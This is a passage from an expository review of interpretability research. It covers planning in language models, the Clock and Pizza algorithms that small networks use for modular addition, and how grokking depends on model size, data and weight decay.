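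Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Injecting a word's feature at the line break usually made the next line start with that word and left its rhyme unchanged. In Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the intervention. This test didn't use a transcoder, so a poor set of features can't explain the result.

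Much larger models do seem to plan at the line break. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. For the carrot couplet, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time.

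### Is there a critical scale for planning?

The answer depends on whether one looks at behaviour, features or the circuit. The change looks most like a threshold in behaviour, where recall of "an" on the article task is zero up to 1.7 billion parameters and above 0.8 at 14 billion. But recall counts only the model's first choice, so a steady change underneath could produce this jump, as in the dispute over arithmetic scores. Suppose a model favours "a" by 2 nats before the noun has any influence, which gives "an" a probability of 12%. A planning signal of 1 nat raises this to 27%, so "a" is still the model's first choice. A signal of 3 nats raises it to 73%, and the first choice becomes "an". Amplifying the features fivefold would strengthen the signal in the same way, which may be why it worked in models that failed unaided.

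The feature counts suggest a possible threshold at a smaller size. The two smallest models had very few planning features, while the 4-billion-parameter model had many on the examples it got right. If planning features appear between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that would be a qualitative change. However, a small model could represent the same nouns in a form that its transcoder does not capture. Jacopin found that the effect of steering varied by more than six orders of magnitude between set-ups with different transcoders, and that this variation was tied more closely to the transcoder than to the model. Comparing feature counts across model sizes is therefore risky.

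The circuit for articles appears to follow the same steps wherever it works, with features for the noun activating features for the article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fail largely when too few noun features are active, so the change from 4 to 14 billion parameters is quantitative. In couplets, reading the rhyme from the line break is a different route from looking back at the rhyme word, so the change Ma and Rui found within Gemma 3 is qualitative. The line-break route does not appear at the same size in every model family, because the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has it and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lacks it.

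According to Hanna and Ameisen, planning depends on model size because a model has to learn a separate way of preparing for the planned word in each kind of task. Each improves its predictions only a little, so the model learns them after it has exhausted simpler improvements. They found no single planning circuit that served every task. This account fits the quantization model. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may create more pressure to plan.

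Hanna and Ameisen's evidence for a trend with size comes from one family, with one model at each of five sizes, because similarly capable families lacked transcoders. Even within that family, training matters as well as size. The Qwen3 base models, which have no instruction tuning, were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned versions of the same size. The instruction-tuned models were better on "is" and "are", and only they ever achieved high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics.

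## Two algorithms for modular addition

The cases so far concern language models, whose circuits researchers know only in part. Modular addition is simple enough that they can reverse-engineer a whole network trained on it. It works like a clock face, where six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Researchers choose a modulus p, usually a prime, and train a network to give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so they can check every answer. Small transformers get all of them right, and researchers have described two algorithms they use.

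### Adding angles: the Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113. They chose the task to study grokking, or delayed generalisation. The procedure they found, now usually called the Clock, begins by turning each number into a point on a circle:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

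The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour takes up 30°. The network then adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score that is highest when c lies at the summed angle:

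score(c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c).

On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The two formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, where 2 is. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock.

With a larger modulus, the neighbours score almost as high as the right answer. For p = 113 and a single frequency, the runner-up gets 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around its circle, so a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another.

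The evidence for this account is strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, and the loss on unseen sums fell to about a fifth of its previous value. But they showed mainly what goes into the MLP and what comes out, and said less about how its neurons produce the products.

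### Averaging and doubling: the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method in a network whose attention they had fixed, so that it gave both numbers the same weight on every input. Such a network can only add the two vectors together before they reach the MLP. Half their sum is the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

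The midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°, half of 240° + 180°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, the opposite direction, even though both sums equal 2 modulo 12. Doubling the angles gives 420° and 60°, which are the same direction. Each answer has two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called Pizza.

The MLP doubles the angle. Its neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones, so a pair of them can compute an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. A real network uses many neurons, each tuned to a different angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that these neurons work like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and their sum approximates an integral equal to the score the network needs. In the network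 they studied most closely, the estimate was off by only 3–5%. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that, in a similar two-layer network, the errors of single neurons cancel when their angles are evenly spread.

The length of the midpoint vector stays in the result:

score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

This extra factor distinguishes the two methods. All the sums in the following table equal 2 on a 12-hour clock, but the Pizza method gives the right answer a lower score as the two numbers get further apart.

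| Sum | Hours between the numbers | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Modulo 12, 10 and 4 sum to 2, while 11 and 5 sum to 4, but the midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle, so a network can't distinguish these sums using the midpoint alone. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. Using several frequencies helps here too. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles.

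### Changing the width and the attention

To find out what determines which of the two methods a network learns, Zhong and colleagues added a setting called the attention rate, which ranges from constant attention at 0 to ordinary attention at 1. They trained one-layer transformers with a width (the length of the vectors) of 128 and attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a second set they also varied the width from 32 to 512, and in a third they used two to four layers. Each network trained on 80% of the sums modulo 59, and the analysis kept only the networks that got every held-out sum right.

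Two measurements classified the networks. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. It is low for a Pizza, in which distance largely determines the score, and high for a Clock. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. It does in a Pizza, where only the sum of the vectors matters, but not in a Clock, which multiplies the vectors, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

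| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 0.17 | 99.4% |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 0.85 | 33.4% |

At a width of 128, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line when attention rate was plotted against width. So at a fixed attention rate near that boundary, widening a network can change its algorithm from the Clock to the Pizza while its accuracy stays at 100%. The width where this happens would be a critical scale that doesn't show up in any benchmark score. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the MLP more than it improves attention.

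The result is less informative about ordinary transformers, which have an attention rate of 1. At that rate, Zhong and colleagues found a Pizza at a width of 1,024, but only after several tries. The boundary also isn't perfectly sharp, since some networks seem to use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many networks they trained, which makes it harder to judge how narrow the transition is.

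The classification also covers only a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and how these networks add is mostly unexplained. Depth may therefore change the algorithm more than width does, in a way that neither the Clock nor the Pizza describes.

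### Are the two methods one algorithm?

The extra factor is a less reliable marker than it first appeared. Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention, which should be Pizzas. In their main network, the Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula accounted for 98%. The Clock formula fits better because each neuron also has a second, weaker frequency, usually twice the main one. This frequency adds to the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. A network can therefore follow the Pizza's steps and still produce scores that look like a Clock's. Zhong and colleagues probably saw a clearer pattern because they isolated one circle at a time, which removes the second frequency.

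Two papers from 2025 go further and argue that the methods are versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave the first remainder are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, so the sum is 10.

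A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but a circle can still narrow down the answer. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If the answer is 10, the first circle gives high scores to 10 and its neighbours on that circle, 3 and 17. The second gives high scores to 10, 30 and 49, and the third to 10, 6 and 14. Only 10 scores highly on all three. The paper calls such a group of neighbours an approximate coset and the whole procedure an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

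This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did so in Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs. It also predicts that individual neurons respond to simple waves of one frequency. In networks of one to four layers, the researchers could usually replace first-layer neurons with such waves without losing accuracy. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers uses every available frequency, 29 of them for p = 59. Adding a layer cuts this to a handful, for reasons the researchers don't know.

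However, the abstract algorithm is broad enough that the Clock and the Pizza count as two implementations of it. The paper compares it to a standard method for searching a network of links, which programmers can implement using different data structures. Zhong and colleagues asked how the neural network combines a and b on a single circle, a step the abstract algorithm doesn't specify.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* addresses that step directly, using the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and 703 newly trained ones. The main text gives 703 as the total, but the appendix gives it as the number for each of four designs. The researchers grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs. In a true Clock, these inputs should lie on a circle, positioned by the angle of a + b. In both published networks, they instead filled the flat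 disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The paper concludes that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

The networks look less alike in the paper's appendices. In the networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also respond directly to a + b, which requires the same multiplication as the Clock. The two measurements used by Zhong and colleagues are also recalculated in the appendix. Neither always distinguishes the designs, but the difference in gradient symmetricity is described there as very strong. Networks with ordinary attention thus seem to be mostly Pizzas with some multiplication added, and the amount varies between networks.

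Whether the two designs run the same algorithm depends on what one compares.

| What one compares | Constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | Identical |
| Narrowing down the answer with several circles | The same |
| Inputs to first-layer neurons | Nearly the same disc |
| Multiplying a's coordinates by b's before the MLP | Absent in one, partial in the other |
| How far the right answer's score depends on a − b | Different on average, with much overlap |

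None of these levels is correct in general, but they support different predictions. Someone who knows only that a network narrows down the answer with several circles can predict roughly how many frequencies it will use. To predict which sums will fail first when circles are removed, you have to know whether the network averages or multiplies. A researcher who had studied a narrow Clock would predict the wrong sums for a wider Pizza, even though both fit the abstract algorithm.

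An apparent difference between networks can also come from the method of analysis. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method than those trained on addition, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this was an artefact of analysing them with waves suited to addition. Multiplication can be turned into addition by writing numbers as powers. For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis used waves in the exponents, only a few frequencies were present, and the network turned out to be adding exponents.

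### Comparing large models

The same ambiguity affects claims about language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which describes the number helix, concludes that all three models it studied use the Clock. In GPT-J, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. But the Pizza also ends with a representation of a + b, so finding one doesn't show which algorithm produced it. A sharper test would check whether the signal for the right answer weakens when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of one of the helix's circles.

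Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built the choice of a level of detail into a formal test. They count two descriptions of an algorithm as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they show that this definition works only if one first fixes that level. To apply it, they make variants of each model by altering only parts outside its circuit. They then check whether one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other model, and if not, the test gives a score close to 1.

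They calibrated the test on networks they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the test gives a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no.

On name identification, scores for models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, respectively, and 0.13 between the families. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand the one with 2.8 billion. The low score between families is harder to interpret, because it compares representations, which training data and design can also change. It is also consistent with Schiffman's finding that the linear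 map transfers between families. Schiffman compared only a few directions that carry the answer, while Sun and Toneva compared much more of what each model represents.

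## Grokking and its dependence on model size

The networks that add by rotating circles first memorise the sums in their training set, and only much later get unseen sums right. A model's size affects whether this delay, known as grokking, occurs at all. Because of the delay, a model tested too early can seem to lack a circuit that further training would reveal.

### From memorised answers to a general rule

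In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with two layers and about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 7, for example, means finding the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. The answer is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Each network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, saw half of the table during training, and had to work out the rest.

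In the best-known run, accuracy on the training half became almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. The researchers chose this run's settings, including no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay is a common technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights during training.

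The delay between memorising and generalising depended heavily on the amount of data. With large training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. When networks saw 25–30% of a table of combined permutations of five objects, withholding another 1% of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tables, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised up to 95% of the entries without learning to predict the rest.

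### The circuit grows before the accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues tracked the changes inside their network for addition modulo 113 as it grokked. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with one update per pass (or epoch) over the training set. Accuracy on the unseen sums jumped after about 10,000 epochs. They knew the finished network used the Clock algorithm with five frequencies, so they could measure how much of that circuit was present earlier in training.

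They did this with progress measures, quantities computed from a model's internals that track a circuit's formation before the behaviour changes. Restricted loss is the loss when only the part of the output that uses the five frequencies is kept, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when that part is removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit for sums it had memorised.

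| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general circuit formed over thousands of epochs in which the network's accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped during cleanup, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Until then, the memorising parts were probably still adding wrong answers to the output on these sums. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes similar interference in a much simpler mathematical model, where leftover contributions from irrelevant features can delay or prevent high test accuracy even when the useful feature has almost the right weight.

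Grokking is therefore a phase change in behaviour, while the underlying circuit changes gradually. However, researchers can compute these progress measures only after training, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the measures can't predict when the phase change will happen.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

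Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Either circuit can answer the training examples. The more efficient one gives the right answer an equally high score with smaller weights. A network that already gets every training example right can therefore still lower its total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

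Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough for grokking: the network can learn a circuit that generalises, that circuit is more efficient than memorising, and it is slower to learn. In their simple simulation of two competing lookup tables, grokking appeared when all three conditions held. The generalising table never took over when it was less efficient, and generalisation was not delayed when both tables learned at the same speed.

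Efficiency depends on the size of the training set, because a memorising circuit has to store something for each example and a generalising one does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 0.02 in squared weights per example, while the generalising circuit needs 30 in total. Memorising then needs 20 for 1,000 examples, which is less than the generalising circuit, and 40 for 2,000 examples, which is more. The two are equal at 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size. Weight decay multiplies both totals by the same factor, so making it stronger can speed up the switch but doesn't change the critical dataset size.

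Varma and colleagues tested this account's predictions on modular addition. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that used only the general circuit did not. The researchers also continued training networks that had learned the whole table, but on only a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the rest fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay. Near it, a few networks ended up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six generalised late and only partly, which is called semi-grokking.

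Nobody had reported ungrokking or semi-grokking before, so finding them is good evidence for the theory. The theory's main gap is that grokking can also occur without weight decay, as it did in the best-known run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) extend this objection in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a one-layer transformer until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a second network on modulus 107 partly by having it imitate the first one's output probabilities. With only 20% of the addition table, networks trained in the ordinary way did not generalise within 30,000 iterations. Networks that imitated the first one did, even without weight decay and while their weights were growing. This shows that a network can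 be large enough for the general circuit and still fail to find it from the data it has. It doesn't show that weight decay is unimportant in ordinary training, because output probabilities provide more information per example than correct answers do.

### Four outcomes set by model size and data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied how model size affects grokking in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113, with 2,000 to 4,000 training examples and 11 random seeds for each combination. A network of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. The critical dataset size therefore falls as models grow. The number of examples a network can memorise rises, which they confirmed by training networks on random answers. Together, these trends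 produce four outcomes.

| Size of the training set | Name | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | Progression | Memorises some examples, then begins to generalise while its training accuracy is still rising |
| Small enough to memorise, but below the critical size | Ungrokking | Memorises everything and never generalises |
| Close to the critical size | Semi-grokking | Memorises everything, then generalises partly |
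| Small enough to memorise, and above the critical size | Grokking | Memorises everything, then generalises almost perfectly |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalise, whereas Varma and colleagues used it for networks that lose the ability.

Accuracy therefore need not rise steadily with size. With 2,600 examples, very narrow networks generalised partly because they couldn't memorise everything. Networks with widths of 24 to 40 could memorise everything and scored zero on unseen sums, and wider ones began to generalise again. Scaling would therefore seem to destroy the circuit between a very narrow network and one of width 32, but to create it between widths 32 and 64. With 4,000 examples or more, accuracy rose steadily with width.

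In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random, so the network could only memorise them. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed close to zero until the model was about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn addition alone. They compare this to emergent abilities in language models, which also have to store many facts while learning general skills. They argue that the network has to keep memorising the random answers, and that only a much larger network has enough parameters left for the general circuit.

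When the researchers split the MLP into two parts, one for each task, addition emerged at a much smaller size, which supports this explanation. But doubling the amount of random data hardly changed the size at which addition emerged, which fits less well. If a lack of room were the whole problem, more random data should have required a larger model, though the sizes tested may have been too far apart to show a twofold shift. The figure of 1,570 is also imprecise, because the researchers varied depth and width together and reported the best of three runs at each size. Still, the size needed for a skill clearly depended here on what else the model had to learn.

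### The size at which the delay begins

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied the size at which models start to grok. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the possible pairs for division modulo a prime p. They varied the width from 10 to 1,000 and used ten seeds for each combination of size and prime. They measured the grokking delay as the number of epochs between 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 98% on the unseen ones. They counted a size as grokking consistently only if all ten seeds had a delay.

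Grokking might begin once a model is large enough to memorise its training set. To test this, Song and Ye first measured how much a model can store, using a method from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on random answers and counted how many bits of information the models retained. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter.

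The size of model needed to memorise a dataset follows from this figure. For p = 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions, and the training set contains half of them, 6,328. The model chooses each answer from 115 tokens, the 113 numbers and two symbols, so a random answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits to specify. The whole set takes

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits,

and a model needs about 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 parameters to store it.

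Grokking did not begin there. Models with well over 55,000 parameters still generalised without any delay, which Song and Ye explain by comparing two speeds. One is how quickly a model memorises a random dataset of the same size, and the other is how quickly it learns to divide unseen pairs. They fitted a formula to each:

epochs to memorise ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f), where f is the share of the model's capacity that the dataset takes up,

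epochs to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11), where P is the number of parameters.

For p = 113, the formulas give the following times.

| Parameters | Share of capacity the dataset takes up | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 104 | 101 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |
| 1 million | 6% | 7 | 21 |

Both processes speed up as models grow, but memorising speeds up much more at first. The smallest model in the table would learn the rule before it memorised the pairs. The two larger ones would memorise first, which creates the delay. The two processes take equally long at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to store the data.

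Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the measured crossing and the size where consistent grokking began were closely correlated (0.988). Grokking typically began about 32% below the crossing, which would be around 165,000 parameters for p = 113. The crossing predicts the order in which datasets start to produce grokking well, but it overestimates the size at which they do. The gap also changed with the training settings, and the results for different depths were inconclusive.

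The formulas also predict an upper limit on the model size at which the delay occurs. For p = 113, the two times become equal again at around 5 million parameters, so the delay should occur only between the two crossings. That range narrows as p grows and disappears at p ≈ 168 (uncertainty interval 149 to 193). In the experiments, five models with primes between 173 and 191 still grokked consistently, but no model did at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction was roughly right for data that Song and Ye had not used to fit the formulas.

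Models on both sides of the threshold at about 165,000 parameters learn to divide, so crossing it changes the delay and not the ability. Below a separate threshold, models learned neither the training pairs nor the unseen ones in the time available. For p = 113, this second threshold was slightly below the 55,000 parameters needed for memorising. Song and Ye measured accuracy and not circuits, so models on the two sides of the 165,000-parameter threshold might also divide in different ways.

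Huang and colleagues' results look different partly because they used less data. Their training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 examples covered at most 31% of the table, close to the critical dataset size, where a change in width can determine whether a network generalises. Song and Ye trained on half the table, which is enough data for every network size that can learn the rule to end up using it instead of memorising, so size mainly affects the order of events in training.

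### How strongly does size matter?

Other experiments from 2026 found weaker effects of size. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a formula to the number of steps before they generalised:

steps ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width, D the fraction of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made networks generalise about four times as fast, while doubling the width made them only 1.2 times as fast. Weight decay also influenced whether they generalised at all. Nearly all networks did so at a strength of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1.

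This conflicts with Song and Ye's formula. Doubling the width of their transformers roughly quadruples the number of parameters, which should make generalisation almost five times as fast. Kataria tested only three widths, from 128 to 512, and ran one seed per configuration, so the exponent for width is uncertain. The two studies also used different network designs. Neither exponent is likely to hold for models in general, and Kataria's result suggests that data and weight decay can easily hide an effect of size.

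Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that depth has no simple effect either. They trained MLPs on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, for 400,000 steps per run. Four of five seeds grokked with two layers, none with four, and three with eight. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and had extra connections that stabilise training. When they doubled the width of the four-layer network, raised the learning rate and weakened the weight decay, all five seeds grokked, so the network had failed because of its training set-up, not its depth.

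Whether there is a delay at all can depend on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the overall size of the weights to make networks grok on images, language and molecules, where grokking does not normally happen, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. A model-size threshold for grokking therefore applies to one particular training recipe.

### Grokking without a new circuit

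Late generalisation can occur without a new circuit forming. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught transformers 40,000 invented facts and asked questions that combine two of them. A real-world equivalent is asking which state the Space Needle's city is in. A model can answer by recalling Seattle and then Washington. The researchers called the intermediate answer, Seattle in this case, the bridge. The transformers applied the same layers repeatedly, so a fact recalled in one pass could be used as input for the next.

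The researchers held back 5% of the facts from all combined questions during training, then tested the model on combinations that used them. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge began to appear reliably in its middle layers on the test questions. Its final answers became stable only after a million steps. For the other 95% of facts, the model had already been using the same route early in training. He and colleagues conclude that grokking brought the held-back facts into an existing circuit. When they added training questions that combined the held-back facts with others, the model used the route for those facts within 300,000 steps.

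They could also produce the delayed jump in accuracy without the circuit. When the extra questions used the held-back facts only in the second step, the accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the bridge did not appear in the middle layers. This model later learned new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. The evidence comes only from transformers that reuse their layers, and from reading what a layer represents rather than changing it. Within those limits, it shows that an accuracy curve alone is not enough to determine which algorithm a model has learned.

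### Does language-model pretraining involve grokking?

Pretraining differs from these experiments because a language model is usually trained on each text about once and can't memorise most of it. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, could store about 43 billion bits. That is about 0.14 bits for each of its 300 billion or so training tokens, far too little to store the text. In Huang and colleagues' terms, such a model is in the progression regime, where it has to generalise to lower its training loss.

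Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size. As the datasets grew, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then generalised more and memorised less. Morris and colleagues call this "grokking", but they use the word for a change that comes with more data rather than for delayed generalisation within one training run. The finding is consistent with Song and Ye's results, in which models that are small relative to their data learn the rule without memorising first.

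Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect smoother learning in language models. Grokking on arithmetic is sharp because there are two clearly separated solutions, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient. Language requires many skills, which probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

Delays do occur for particular skills, however. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten snapshots of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers treated a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. They found that performance on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge improved some time after the model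 had memorised related training texts. The delay varied between groups, and there was no single moment when the whole model grokked.

They also looked at which experts each text passed through. After the loss on the memorised texts had levelled off, the routes of different texts began to overlap more, which suggests that the model was replacing separate solutions with shared ones. Of the evidence from pretraining, this comes closest to the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues saw, though the routes do not show what the experts compute.

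The delayed jumps are less convincing. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the snapshot from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group must rise at that snapshot, however smoothly the model learns. They then matched groups of questions to groups of training texts with similar content, which can't show that the texts caused the improvement. They also acknowledge that low loss on a text may mean that the model predicts it well, not that it has memorised it. They examined only one model, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

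*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on five grammatical phenomena. It separates test sentences whose critical phrases have already appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrases have not. Comparing the two groups at successive training snapshots can show when a model begins to generalise a grammatical rule, which is not visible in the training loss alone. Three sizes within a fourfold range are too few to establish how the delay before generalisation depends on model size.

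*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) applies the term to copying from the prompt. The overall loss fell quickly early in training, while the ability to copy lagged behind and then rose abruptly, as in the work on induction heads. Regularisation techniques that speed up grokking, such as weight decay, also sped up or strengthened copying. The resemblance to grokking is limited, because the early fall in loss comes mostly from other skills, such as predicting common words, and no evidence shows that the model first memorised a solution to copying and then replaced it. The quantization model also predicts a delay between the fall in overall loss and the improvement of a single skill, without any grokking.

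### A missing circuit or an unfinished run

Grokking makes it harder to tell whether a small model lacks a circuit or simply hasn't finished learning it. At epoch 9,000, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained still failed on unseen sums, even though the general circuit had been forming for more than 7,000 epochs.

Differences between seeds make this worse. Of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer networks, three generalised by step 34,000, one at step 212,000, and one had still not generalised by step 400,000. If the experiment had stopped at 100,000 steps, two of the networks would have seemed to lack the circuit, although all five differed only in seed. With one run per size, such a difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale. Training for longer can also mislead, because a model that had a circuit can lose it if training continues on too little data.

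The same doubt applies to language models. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model fails at name identification, perhaps because it is too small for the circuit or because it needed more training than the larger models to reach the same point.

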